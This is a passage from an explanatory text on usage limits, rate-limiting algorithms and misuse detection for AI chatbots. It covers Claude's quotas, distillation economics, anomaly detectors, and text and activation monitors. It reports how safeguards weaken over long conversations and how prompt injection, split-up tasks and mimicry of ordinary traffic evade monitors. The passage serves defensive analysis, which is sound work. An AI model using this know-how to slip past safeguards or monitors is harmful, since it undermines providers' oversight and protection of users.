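Limits on Copilot, the chatbot's successor, now depend mainly on capacity. In *Standard and Priority access to Copilot capabilities* (2025), Microsoft told business customers that some features would move from fixed limits to access based on available capacity. As of October 2026, Microsoft promises individual subscribers "extensive usage" of chat without giving a number, and says that limits may vary with system conditions. Free users can chat "subject to available capacity and limits", and can upgrade or come back later when they reach a limit.

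### Long conversations and long inputs

Microsoft worried about long sessions mostly because of quality, but length can also weaken a model's safeguards. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest several reasons. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with short, single prompts, so a long conversation looks unlike the training examples. The model's earlier replies stay in the text it reads before answering, and a partial concession may lead to more. Models also use long text unevenly, so an instruction or warning sign can lose influence when surrounded by much other material, even within a single long input.

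Salmani and Lewis had one copy of a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request while another copy answered. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was safe. They tested three models that anyone can download, each with one request for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, 96 percent of first replies were safe, compared with 49 percent of sixth replies and about 30 percent of fifty-first replies.

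About 70 percent of the decline had therefore happened by the sixth reply, so a cap of ten turns would have come too late to prevent most of it. That cap would have interrupted only 3.7 percent of the conversations in WildChat, the public collection described earlier. A cap of two or three turns might prevent more of the decline, but it would make the chatbot useless for most extended work.

Forcing a user to start again doesn't always help either. In four of the six combinations, practically every first reply was safe, so a fresh start would almost always bring back safe replies. In the worst combination, only 85 percent of first replies were safe. If attempts are independent, five fresh conversations would give a 56 percent chance of at least one unsafe answer, even if each ended after one reply.

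The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of persistence, since the simulated user never gave up. The classifier tended to rate the user's messages as less harmful as the conversation went on, while the answers got worse, which suggests that the accumulated history matters. But an innocent-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful aim. The experiment used two requests and one automated judge, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as typical of other models.

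Other evidence suggests that length does little damage in harmless conversations. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of how models respond to children, found that repeated follow-up questions often led to worse answers on subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and health, while answers to harmless prompts were generally more stable. A cap on every conversation would therefore interrupt many people whose conversations were not getting riskier.

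OpenAI acknowledged the problem in *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 statement about users in distress. The statement followed a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT at length. As quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the company said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

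OpenAI's later response, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), was to train ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and those written without them.

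A cap on turns can weaken a safeguard that relies on earlier messages. Clearing the conversation removes whatever was causing the model to make mistakes, but it also removes the messages that would have made a later request look dangerous. A provider that ends sessions early needs some way to carry the warning signs into the next session.

Caps on input length have a different drawback, which affects people with long documents. A limit set three standard deviations above the average message in WildChat would be about 5,100 tokens, or just under 4,000 words of English, and would exclude a great many contracts, academic papers and computer programs. If the limit applied to each message separately, users could paste in a document piece by piece, but so could anyone trying to get past the model's safeguards with a long text. A limit on the whole conversation would prevent this workaround, but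 would also make it impossible to work on the whole document at once.

Anthropic limits the length of a Claude conversation according to how much text the model can handle. On paid plans, that is up to a million tokens for its newest models and 200,000 or 500,000 for others, including space for the reply. When a conversation nears the limit, Claude can now summarize the earlier messages and continue, if the user has turned on code execution. This limit protects little against abuse, because a conversation can continue well past the point where Salmani and Lewis saw safeguards weaken.

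### Limits that don't come from a baseline

Some limits on conversation length are based on a judgment about what is good for people rather than on ordinary use. In October 2025, the companion chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. Until then, it limited those users to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit further.

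California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, also uses a fixed period. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The user can then keep chatting.

A limit of this kind doesn't change when habits do. If teenagers came to spend four hours a day with chatbots, a threshold at the 99th percentile would rise with their use, and four hours would count as normal, but the three-hour reminder would reach more of them. A false positive rate also means little here, because the rule applies to every minor and isn't an accusation. The operator's practical difficulties are knowing who is a minor and deciding whether someone who stops for dinner is still in the same interaction.

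### How rate limits count

The simplest rate limit counts requests in fixed periods. If a service allows 100 requests an hour and resets the count on the hour, a customer could send 100 at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00, getting 200 through in about a minute without breaking the rule.

A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests made in the previous 60 minutes whenever a new one arrives. The second batch would have to wait until 11:59. However, the service has to store the time of every recent request, which takes a lot of memory with millions of customers. A common approximation stores only two totals, one for the previous clock hour and one for the current hour. At 11:15, three quarters of the previous hour still falls within the last 60 minutes, so the service adds three quarters of that hour's total to the current one. With 80 requests between 10:00 and 11:00 and 30 since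 then, the estimate is 60 + 30 = 90, and the customer can send ten more. The approximation assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spaced, so it can be wrong for someone who sent them all at once.

Claude's subscription limits are closer to fixed windows. According to Anthropic, the five-hour window opens with a user's first message and resets in full five hours later, while the weekly quota resets at a fixed time assigned to each account. Someone could send one short message at 8:00, use most of the allowance between 12:30 and 1:00, and then have a full allowance again. In *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026), a subscriber describes scheduling heavy work for just after the weekly reset, when a coding agent that may run for two hours has a full allowance.

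Users who misjudge a limit with a long window can be locked out for days. In *Pro Plan usage limits*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying subscriber reports a seven-day lockout after about two days of normal use. An hourly limit would have made the same person wait at most an hour.

The *token bucket* is a popular alternative to both kinds of window. Its "tokens" are permissions to send a request, not tokens of text, so they are called credits here. Each customer has a bucket that holds a limited number of credits and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one credit, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses or delays further requests. Anthropic's developer documentation has described its API limits as working this way.

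For example, take a bucket that holds 20 credits and gains one every three seconds.

| Time | Credits available | Requests sent | Accepted | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 12 seconds | 9 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 90 seconds | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

By 90 seconds, 20 more credits have arrived, but the bucket holds at most 20, so five are lost. A bucket of size *B* that refills at rate *r* accepts at most *B* + *rt* requests in a period of length *t*. Here that is 40 in the first minute and 1,220 in the first hour. The bucket size determines how large a burst can be, but the refill rate matters far more over longer periods.

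With a token bucket, a provider can base the bucket size on ordinary users' busiest minutes and the refill rate on their busiest hours. A student who sends 15 messages just before a deadline then gets through, while a script that sends a request every second for an hour soon runs out of credits. A script that sends one request every ten minutes still gets through, so the provider also needs a daily or weekly limit.

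The unit a limit counts matters as much as the period it covers. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens of text a minute, someone who keeps rewording a refused request, at 200 tokens per attempt, could make 500 attempts a minute. A limit of 50 requests a minute would allow only 50. Someone who has the model summarize reports of 50,000 tokens each could process only two a minute under the token limit, but 50 under the request limit, or 2.5 million tokens. A request limit is better at hindering repeated attempts, while a token limit is better at hindering bulk copying of a model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic apply both kinds of limit to their API customers.

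A provider that limits tokens doesn't know how long a reply will be until the model has written it, so it has to either reserve room for the longest possible reply or let customers sometimes exceed the limit. Long conversations also use many tokens because the model has to process the earlier messages again at each turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the 40th turn involves 20,000 tokens, and the whole conversation involves 410,000. Forty separate one-turn conversations would involve only 20,000 in total. Providers can store and reuse some of the earlier processing, which reduces the cost, but a token limit still discourages long conversations even without a cap on their length. The same sentence also takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so equal token limits don't give everyone equal use.

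### Claude's weekly quota

In the summer of 2025, many subscribers to Claude's $200-a-month plan found that they could no longer use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after a few requests. The company had given no explanation, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*. On July 28, Anthropic announced that it would add a weekly quota to the existing five-hour limit from August 28. In its email to subscribers, reproduced in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, the company blamed account sharing, resale and round-the-clock use, and estimated that the quota would affect fewer than 5 percent of users "based on current usage patterns."

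An example in Anthropic's public posts, quoted by Willison (2025), shows why the company was concerned. One customer on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" in model usage. If that means dollars in a month, the customer received usage worth at least 100 times the plan's price. A reseller could profit greatly from that gap, but a legitimate programmer with a large project could also benefit from it, at the same cost to Anthropic.

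The published allowances only loosely match the stated targets. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic told subscribers to the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours with the larger Opus 4. Because a week has 168 hours, only people running several copies of Sonnet at once could reach the Sonnet quota. But a programmer using Opus during ordinary office hours might run out by Friday.

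Many subscribers objected that Anthropic was punishing heavy users for what a few rule breakers had done. The objection has some force, because the limit affected nearly 5 percent of subscribers, and most of them had done nothing wrong unless a large share of heavy users were sharing or reselling accounts. Anthropic didn't say how many had broken its rules. But customers who reached the limit could pay standard API prices to continue, which suggests that the limit was mainly a way to ration capacity.

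A dispute at the coding tool company Cursor shows how hard it is to tell these groups apart by volume alone. In *Just confused on usage in this new plan*, a thread on the company's forum, a staff member tells a subscriber that their use is exceptional even for the top 0.1 percent. It averages one request every 90 seconds, 24 hours a day, which the staff member takes as a sign of automation or sharing. The subscriber denies sharing the account and points out that all the logins come from one home and one office. That rate adds up to 960 requests a day, or one every 30 seconds over an eight-hour day. Sending that many by hand would be exhausting, but the rate is plausible if a coding agent makes several requests for each instruction.

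Anthropic's 2026 changes tracked its supply of computing power. By then it was also lowering the five-hour limits for some subscribers at busy times. In May it ended that practice for Claude Code and doubled the five-hour limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increases to new computing deals, one of which would provide more than 220,000 chips within a month. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* records that a week later the company temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly quota by 50 percent. It then extended the offer four times. With the last extension, according to Vonk, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent and that capacity might be tight for some weeks.

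Anthropic settled on a quota 25 percent above the original level from September 14, instead of 50 percent, a cut of 17 percent from what subscribers had at the time (125/150 is about 0.83). Saini's (2026) headline, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, presents this as an increase. Reece (2026), who had to read the announcement a few times, called it "actually bad news". Both descriptions are accurate. Many people had presumably built their work around the higher quota over the summer, as Vonk had.

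On October 30, Anthropic renamed the $200 plan Ultra and removed its five-hour limit for verified accounts, but kept the weekly quota. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), most existing subscribers got the change at once, while some newer accounts had to wait for verification, which is meant to prevent fraud and abuse. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林承志, 2026) explains that verification is automatic and based on evidence such as account and payment records, and that confirming a phone number isn't enough. Anthropic doesn't say how long verification takes.

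Anthropic had thus partly separated two purposes that it had combined in 2025. The weekly quota still divides capacity among all subscribers, while the five-hour limit on Ultra now restricts only accounts the company has less reason to trust. This is clearly an improvement for long-standing customers, but a new customer with an urgent project still has to wait and may not know for how long.

### How many accounts a task needs

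Any limit on an account leaves open the possibility of using more accounts. Suppose that a task requires *N* requests, that each account can send *r* requests a day, and that the task must be finished in *T* days. Each account can contribute *rT* requests, so the task needs

accounts = N/(rT),

rounded up to a whole number. For a rival company that wants a million answers from a model within 30 days, a cap of 220 requests a day means 1,000,000/(220 × 30), or 152 accounts. With only one account, it would need more than 12 years.

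The next table applies several caps to the previous section's example chatbot, which has 10 million accounts. It assumes each of the rival's accounts costs $20 for the month.

| Daily cap | Accounts the rival needs | Cost to the rival | Ordinary accounts over the cap each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 81 | $1,620 | 1,000 |
| 220 | 152 | $3,040 | 10,000 |
| 102 | 327 | $6,540 | 100,000 |
| 52 | 642 | $12,840 | 500,000 |

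Lowering the cap from 412 to 52 makes the rival's project about eight times as expensive but interrupts 500 times as many ordinary people. The extra cost, about $11,000, is trivial for a company that trains AI models. This is a poor tradeoff because the rival's costs rise only in inverse proportion to the cap, while the number of ordinary users who exceed it grows much faster.

Delay can matter more than money. A rival that could obtain only ten accounts would need about 15 months at 220 requests a day, and by then the model it was copying would probably be out of date. A spammer who wants to exploit this week's news has even less time. The cap is therefore most useful against people who are in a hurry and have trouble getting accounts, although real campaigns have obtained a great many.

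For small tasks the formula gives a number below one, so a single account is enough. Someone who wants to try 500 versions of a refused request could finish on the third day under a daily cap of 220, or on the tenth under a cap of 52. Neither cap affects someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

A provider can also make large campaigns harder, without capping more ordinary users, by raising the price of each account. Under the formula, the rival's total cost is the number of accounts multiplied by the price of each, so doubling the price has the same effect as halving the cap. A provider can raise the price by requiring a payment record or some history of normal use before it grants a full allowance, as Anthropic does with Ultra. With a cap of 220 and a price of $200 per account, the rival would pay $30,400, more than twice as much as with a cap of 52 at $20, and the number of ordinary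 users over the cap would stay at 10,000. The burden shifts to new customers, who have to build up a record first, and to people who can't easily provide the evidence.

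## Detecting unusual behavior with models of benign traffic

A rival copying a model can send 200 messages a day and stay under a cap of 220. On the example chatbot with 10 million accounts, about 14,000 ordinary accounts also send at least 200, so message count alone can't identify the rival. Its messages may differ from other people's in their timing, their subjects or how closely they resemble one another. An anomaly score that combines several such features can be high even when none of them is extreme on its own.

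### Scoring several features together

For one feature, a natural score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose a chatbot's operator records how many messages each account sends in a week and how many topics those messages cover, and takes logarithms of both counts because they have heavy tails. People who send more messages tend to raise more topics, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Account A is two standard deviations above the mean on both features, while account B is two above on messages but one below on topics.

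A threshold of three standard deviations on either feature would flag neither account. Adding up the deviations doesn't help, because A's are larger. But A is probably just a busy person with many interests, whereas B sends a great many messages about very little. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an account lies from the mean after allowing for how the features usually vary together. With two features, where the account's deviations are *x* and *y* and the correlation is *r*, the distance *D* is given by

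D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

| Account | Messages | Topics | D² | D | Ordinary accounts at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1 in 9 |
| B | +2 | −1 | 22.8 | 4.8 | 1 in 88,000 |

The last column assumes that the logarithms follow bell curves. An operator that doubts this can set the threshold on *D* from its own records, using the percentile or conformal methods described earlier. With either threshold, B may be collecting answers on one subject for a rival or may be the translator with 200 pages left.

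An *isolation forest* finds unusual accounts without using means or correlations. A program picks a feature at random, cuts the accounts into two groups at a random value, and repeats this within each group until every account is alone. Unusual accounts tend to be alone after only a few cuts. If five accounts send 10, 12, 14, 15 and 95 messages, the first cut falls somewhere between 10 and 95, and it has a 94 percent chance (80/85) of isolating the 95. The account with 12 messages needs at least two cuts, one on each side. The program repeats the whole process many times and scores each account by the average number of cuts needed to isolate it. The method works well on a mixed population, but because it cuts one feature at a time, it can take many cuts to isolate an account like B, which is unusual only in its combination of features.

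Adding features can make abuse harder to detect. Each one raises the typical account's *D²* by about 1, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate. For a rate of one in 1,000, the threshold on *D²* is 13.8 with two features, 29.6 with ten and 86.7 with 50. If B is ordinary in all the added features, its chance of crossing the threshold falls from 100 percent with two features to about 56 percent with ten and 6 percent with 50. The operator therefore needs some idea of what abuse looks like to choose features, even though the method uses no examples of abuse.

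### PRADA

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) applied anomaly detection to a customer's whole stream of queries. To their knowledge, this was the first general method for detecting the theft of AI models. They worked with models that classify images. An attacker can copy such a model by submitting images, recording the labels it returns and training a new model on the results. Attackers at the time often started with a few real images and altered them in steps of a chosen size, to learn as much as possible from each answer.

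PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the most similar image the same customer has already submitted in the same class. For ordinary customers these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker's altered images produce many distances that are nearly equal. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA scores how well they fit a bell curve, where 1 is a perfect fit, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

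Juuti and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by recording a period of purely ordinary use and choosing the highest value that raises no false alarms in it. For a model that recognized handwritten digits, this value was 0.96, and PRADA then caught two attacks within 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560. For a model that recognized traffic signs, the value was 0.87, and PRADA missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four but also raised many false alarms when the researchers simulated a self-driving car submitting a series of photos of the same sign as it approached.

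*D-ADD* (2025), a later paper on defenses against model theft, reports that PRADA suits attacks like those, which mix real images with synthetic ones, but not more general copying methods. PRADA also does badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original procedure to queries for language models and found that it flagged 52 percent of ordinary users and 49 percent of attackers.

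### Comparing windows of traffic

Liu and colleagues proposed a replacement that compares the overall mix of queries with the usual mix. One question about drug interactions is ordinary, but 1,500 in a row would be unusual on most services. The method has four steps.

1. Convert each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Draw two batches of 1,500 queries from past ordinary traffic and measure how much they differ. Repeat this many times.
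3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those differences.
4. Compare each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 ordinary batches. Flag the window if the average difference exceeds the threshold.

The window can hold one account's queries or those of many accounts together. The measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It is the average similarity between two queries in the ordinary batch, plus the average similarity between two queries in the new window, minus twice the average similarity between a query from the batch and a query from the window:

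MMD² = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 avg k(x, y)

- *x* and *x*′ are two different queries from the ordinary batch.
- *y* and *y*′ are two different queries from the new window.
- *k* is the similarity of two embeddings, exp(−*d*²/2*w*²), where *d* is the distance between them. It is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
- *w* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of *w*, so that little depends on any one of them.

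If the window has the usual mix of queries, all three averages are about the same, say 0.40, and the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. If the window is mostly about mathematics, its queries resemble one another more (0.60) and ordinary queries less (0.35), so the result is 0.40 + 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones and adapted several older methods for comparison. Some test windows contained only attack queries, and others mixed them with ordinary queries.

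| Method | Ordinary windows flagged | Detected, 5% attack queries | Detected, 10% | Detected, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one in seven ordinary windows. MMD flagged only 0.3 percent of them, which is surprisingly low given that a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag 5 percent. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each new window's score is an average of 20 and so varies less.

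In tests on five of the pairings, where 5 percent of the queries were attacks, the detector caught 74 percent of attacks with windows of 1,500 queries but only 1 percent with windows of 100. At 10 messages a day, a typical account on the example chatbot would take five months to fill a window of 1,500. For most users, the operator would have to pool queries from many accounts, and a flag on the pool wouldn't identify whose queries caused it.

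The reference traffic also has to be free of attacks. When 1 percent of the reference queries were attacks, detection of the most diluted attacks fell from 60 to 31 percent. At 5 percent, the detector flagged 63 percent of the clean windows, because they no longer resembled the reference, and caught almost none of the windows in which 5 percent of the queries were attacks. Abuse in the baseline can therefore raise this detector's false positive rate, whereas it makes a simple percentile threshold too lenient.

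### Why the false alarm rate rose on real traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026) tested MMD on successive weeks of real conversations from WildChat, treating each IP address as an account. The threshold was set from the eight preceding weeks to give false alarms 1 percent of the time, but the actual rate was 11.6 percent. At that rate, a provider that checked its traffic weekly would get about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

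Detection also fell. Khilar inserted campaigns of 50 accounts, which made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in each window. MMD caught 60 percent of campaigns that used a large set of mathematics problems, 32 percent of those that used programming tasks, and 1 percent of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. When the threshold was set in hindsight so that exactly 1 percent of ordinary windows exceeded it, MMD still caught 58 percent of the mathematics campaigns. MMD could therefore rank these campaigns above most ordinary traffic, but the provider couldn't know in advance where to set the threshold.

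Several differences from the earlier benchmark help explain this. Liu and colleagues took their reference queries and ordinary test queries from the same collections, in an 80/20 split, whereas each week's traffic in WildChat had drifted away from the reference. Later weeks also contained more extreme individual users than any of the weeks Khilar used for calibration. The number of active accounts varied from week to week, which shifts most scores of this kind, while the benchmark's windows always held 1,500 queries.

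Real queries also come in related groups, as when students work on the same assignment or a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. If 1,500 queries come from 50 people who each ask 30 related questions, the mix varies much more from window to window than it would with 1,500 unrelated queries. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's questions, the window is about as informative as 385 independent queries (1,500 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.1). A benchmark that draws queries individually from a large collection breaks up these groups, which makes ordinary windows look more alike than they are. Khilar recommends calibrating on whole past weeks for this reason.

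There are few whole weeks to calibrate on, though. Even without drift, a new week would have a one-in-nine (11 percent) chance of scoring higher than all eight weeks before it. Khilar observed a false-alarm rate close to that, but the match may be partly a coincidence, because a different score with the same eight-week calibration raised false alarms only 0.7 percent of the time. Khilar designed that score to find groups of accounts acting together. It is a ratio of two measurements of the same group, so weekly changes in topics and numbers largely cancel out.

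A provider with millions of paying customers may have steadier traffic than WildChat, but it would still have to measure its own false alarm rate over many weeks before relying on the threshold.

### Learning from labeled sessions

A provider that has already caught some abusers can train a *supervised* detector, which learns from examples labeled as abusive or legitimate. The detector can give weight to the features that separate the two groups and ignore harmless oddities. Correct labels are hard to get. No provider has published a labeled collection of abusive use, so Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, wrote a simulator that generates sessions for an imaginary AI company. All the results below come from simulated data.

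The simulator gives each abusive campaign a goal, a level of skill and a group of accounts (about 12 on average for distillation). These accounts behave like casual users for the first days or weeks, then test the service, and finally collect answers. Lee compares a distillation account in that last phase with a heavy legitimate user.

| Feature | Heavy legitimate user | Distillation account | Lee's assessment |
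|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 5 | 4 | Overlap |
| Requests per session | 25 | 33 | Overlap |
| Tokens per session | 3,000 | 1,800 | Overlap |
| Average time between requests | 12 seconds | 3 seconds | Partly separable |
| Variation in that time | 45 seconds | 8 seconds | Key signal |
| Use through the API | 25% | 95% | Separable |
| Variety of query structure | 0.43 | 0.25 | Separable |
| New subject areas covered | 0.20 | 0.50 | Separable |

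The two accounts send almost the same number of requests a day, 125 and 132. The legitimate account uses twice as many tokens, so a token cap would stop it first. The distillation account differs in its timing, its sentence patterns and its steady progression through new subjects.

Lee chose these differences when writing the simulator, so they aren't evidence about real campaigns. The simulated distillation account uses about 55 tokens per request, which is far too few for a rival that wants long, detailed answers. In WildChat, the average user message alone has 296 tokens. A legitimate developer who runs a test script overnight would also have regular timing and repetitive prompts.

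Lee trained *gradient-boosted trees*, a long series of small decision trees that each correct some of the errors left by the earlier ones, on the simulated sessions. The features included totals and averages over the previous seven days, since a single session often contains little evidence of abuse. The training labels imitated those an operator would have, which come mainly from its own record of suspensions. Some suspensions were mistaken, and many abusers had escaped suspension. Only 10 percent of distillation sessions ever received a label, typically after about 90 days.

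Lee then evaluated the same detector against three sets of labels. The main measure was *average precision*, the precision averaged over all detection rates as the threshold loosens. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate.

| Labels used for grading | Sessions labeled abusive | Average precision | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
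|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigators' confirmed cases | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| The operator's usual records | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

An operator that trusted its own records would think this nearly perfect detector was mediocre. Out of 100,000 sessions, 3,220 are abusive, but the operator has recorded only 1,470 as abusive, so it counts at least 1,750 abusive sessions as legitimate. A 1 percent false positive rate, measured against those records, means 985 flagged sessions, all of which could be abuse that nobody had caught.

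Training worked well despite the bad labels, but the simulation probably understates the difficulty. Within each type of abuse, the simulator selects at random which accounts the operator catches, so a skilled imitator is as likely to be labeled correctly as a clumsy one. Real operators catch clumsy abusers more often, so their records would label many skilled abusers as legitimate, and a detector trained on those records might learn to do the same.

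The simulated detector was also poor at recognizing some types of abuse. Its average precision against the true labels was 0.79 for distillation but only 0.25 for harmful use, such as writing malware, and 0.01 for misuse of the model's tools. Lee suggests that the last two types had too few examples or that the features missed what was distinctive about them. A person asking for malware may well send requests with the same timing and volume as any other programmer, in which case only the content of the conversation can distinguish them.

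### Monitors that read content or activations

A *text monitor* is a second language model that reads a conversation and rates how harmful it is. An *activation probe* is a much smaller classifier that uses the first model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. A probe adds little computation because the model already computes those numbers. Both monitors score harm directly instead of unusual behavior, but the operator usually sets the threshold on that score by checking how many harmless conversations it would flag.

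*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam, trained on more than a million labeled passages from sessions in which an AI agent carried out computing tasks. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a separate set, counting a session as flagged if any passage crossed the threshold. At this setting, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7 percent for the text monitor Kimi K3.

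The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from over a million decisions by the same language model that had labeled the passages according to a detailed policy. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, received written instructions and judged each passage once.

The false positive rate depended on whose sessions the probe monitored. It was 5.44 percent on new harmless sessions from the same sources, close to the target, and 5.73 percent on 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity, but only 0.56 percent (18 sessions) on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A company whose employees defend computer networks could therefore expect far more false alarms than one that writes accounting software. Kimi K3 flagged only one of the coding sessions, although it judged each session as a whole while the probe checked continuously.

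In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 configurations of text monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a malicious instruction arrives in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, an attack called *prompt injection*. Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

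A monitor that read the whole conversation and rated the intent behind the requests detected 96 percent of the split-up tasks. It was almost useless against prompt injection, where no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63 percent. When asked to rate what the agent was doing instead of what people had asked for, the monitor detected over 94 percent of both the split-up tasks and the prompt injections.

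Detection rates like these count a flag anywhere in the transcript as a success. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. For the split-up tasks, even the best configuration placed its first flag in that window only half the time, mostly because monitors flagged too early. Many early flags came during harmless preparatory steps, and a monitor that reacts to such steps may also stop people who would never have gone further.

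Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that rated its actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of transcripts with most underlying models. The 10 percent limit didn't cover these transcripts because it applied only to tasks that were harmless from the start. An operator has to decide whether to count flagged users whose requests the model declined as false positives.

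Pramod and colleagues mostly chose thresholds using the same harmless transcripts they used to measure performance. When they set the threshold beforehand on separate transcripts, as an operator would have to, the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the main models.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar problem with activation probes that predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction. Thresholds set for a 10 percent false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7 to 20.0 percent on new cases. One probe scored a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one 92 percent of the time, but it caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms. This can happen when a few harmless cases score higher than nearly all the harmful ones, because those few determine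 a strict threshold.

Gao also calculates how many harmless cases an operator needs before it can be 95 percent confident that a threshold meets a target false positive rate, *F*. The minimum is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*), rounded up. For a target of 5 percent this is 59 cases, for one in 1,000 it is 2,995, and for one in 10,000 it is nearly 30,000. The cases must be independent and resemble later use, so 59 conversations from one customer wouldn't be enough. An operator with only the minimum number of cases has to set the threshold at the highest harmless score among them, which may be too high to catch much abuse.

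### Five percent of a public service

A false positive rate of 5 percent is convenient for comparing monitors in research, where a test may have only a few thousand harmless sessions. Suppose each of the example chatbot's 10 million accounts has one conversation a day, and 1,000 of these conversations are abusive. In the next table, the monitor catches 931 of them, based on the probe's detection rate on harmful passages, and the false positive rate varies.

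| False positive rate | Legitimate conversations flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.56% | 56,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 48% |

At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the system flags more than 500 legitimate conversations for every abusive one. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the operator would need over 5,000 full-time reviewers. Lower rates would require far fewer reviewers, but the stricter threshold would also miss more abuse, so the table makes those rates look better than they would be in practice.

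The number of false alarms also depends on whether the 5 percent applies to each conversation or to each check within it. Gao points out that a monitor that wrongly flags 5 percent of individual checks will flag 40 percent of harmless cases if each case gets ten independent checks. For the example chatbot, that would be 4 million conversations a day. Alfano and colleagues avoided this by setting their threshold on whole sessions, but a threshold set on short sessions could still flag too many long ones.

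A false positive rate of 5 percent is more reasonable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second, more accurate monitor. The operator then runs the expensive monitor on only about a twentieth of its traffic. If the second monitor flags 80 percent of the abusive conversations it receives and 1 percent of the legitimate ones, about 745 abusive and 5,000 legitimate conversations remain, and precision rises from 0.2 to 13 percent. This calculation assumes that the second monitor clears most of the first one's mistakes, but some legitimate users, such as a security engineer testing an employer's own network, could easily set off both.

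## Adversaries who imitate ordinary users

An anomaly detector compares each account with ordinary use, so abusers have a reason to make their traffic look ordinary. A campaign can divide its work among so many accounts that none is busy, mix its requests with harmless ones, or forward requests that real people wrote. Abusers can also split a task such as preparing a cyberattack into requests that each look harmless. Most public measurements concern distillation campaigns, which need a great many answers and so have the most traffic to hide.

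### The 2026 distillation campaigns

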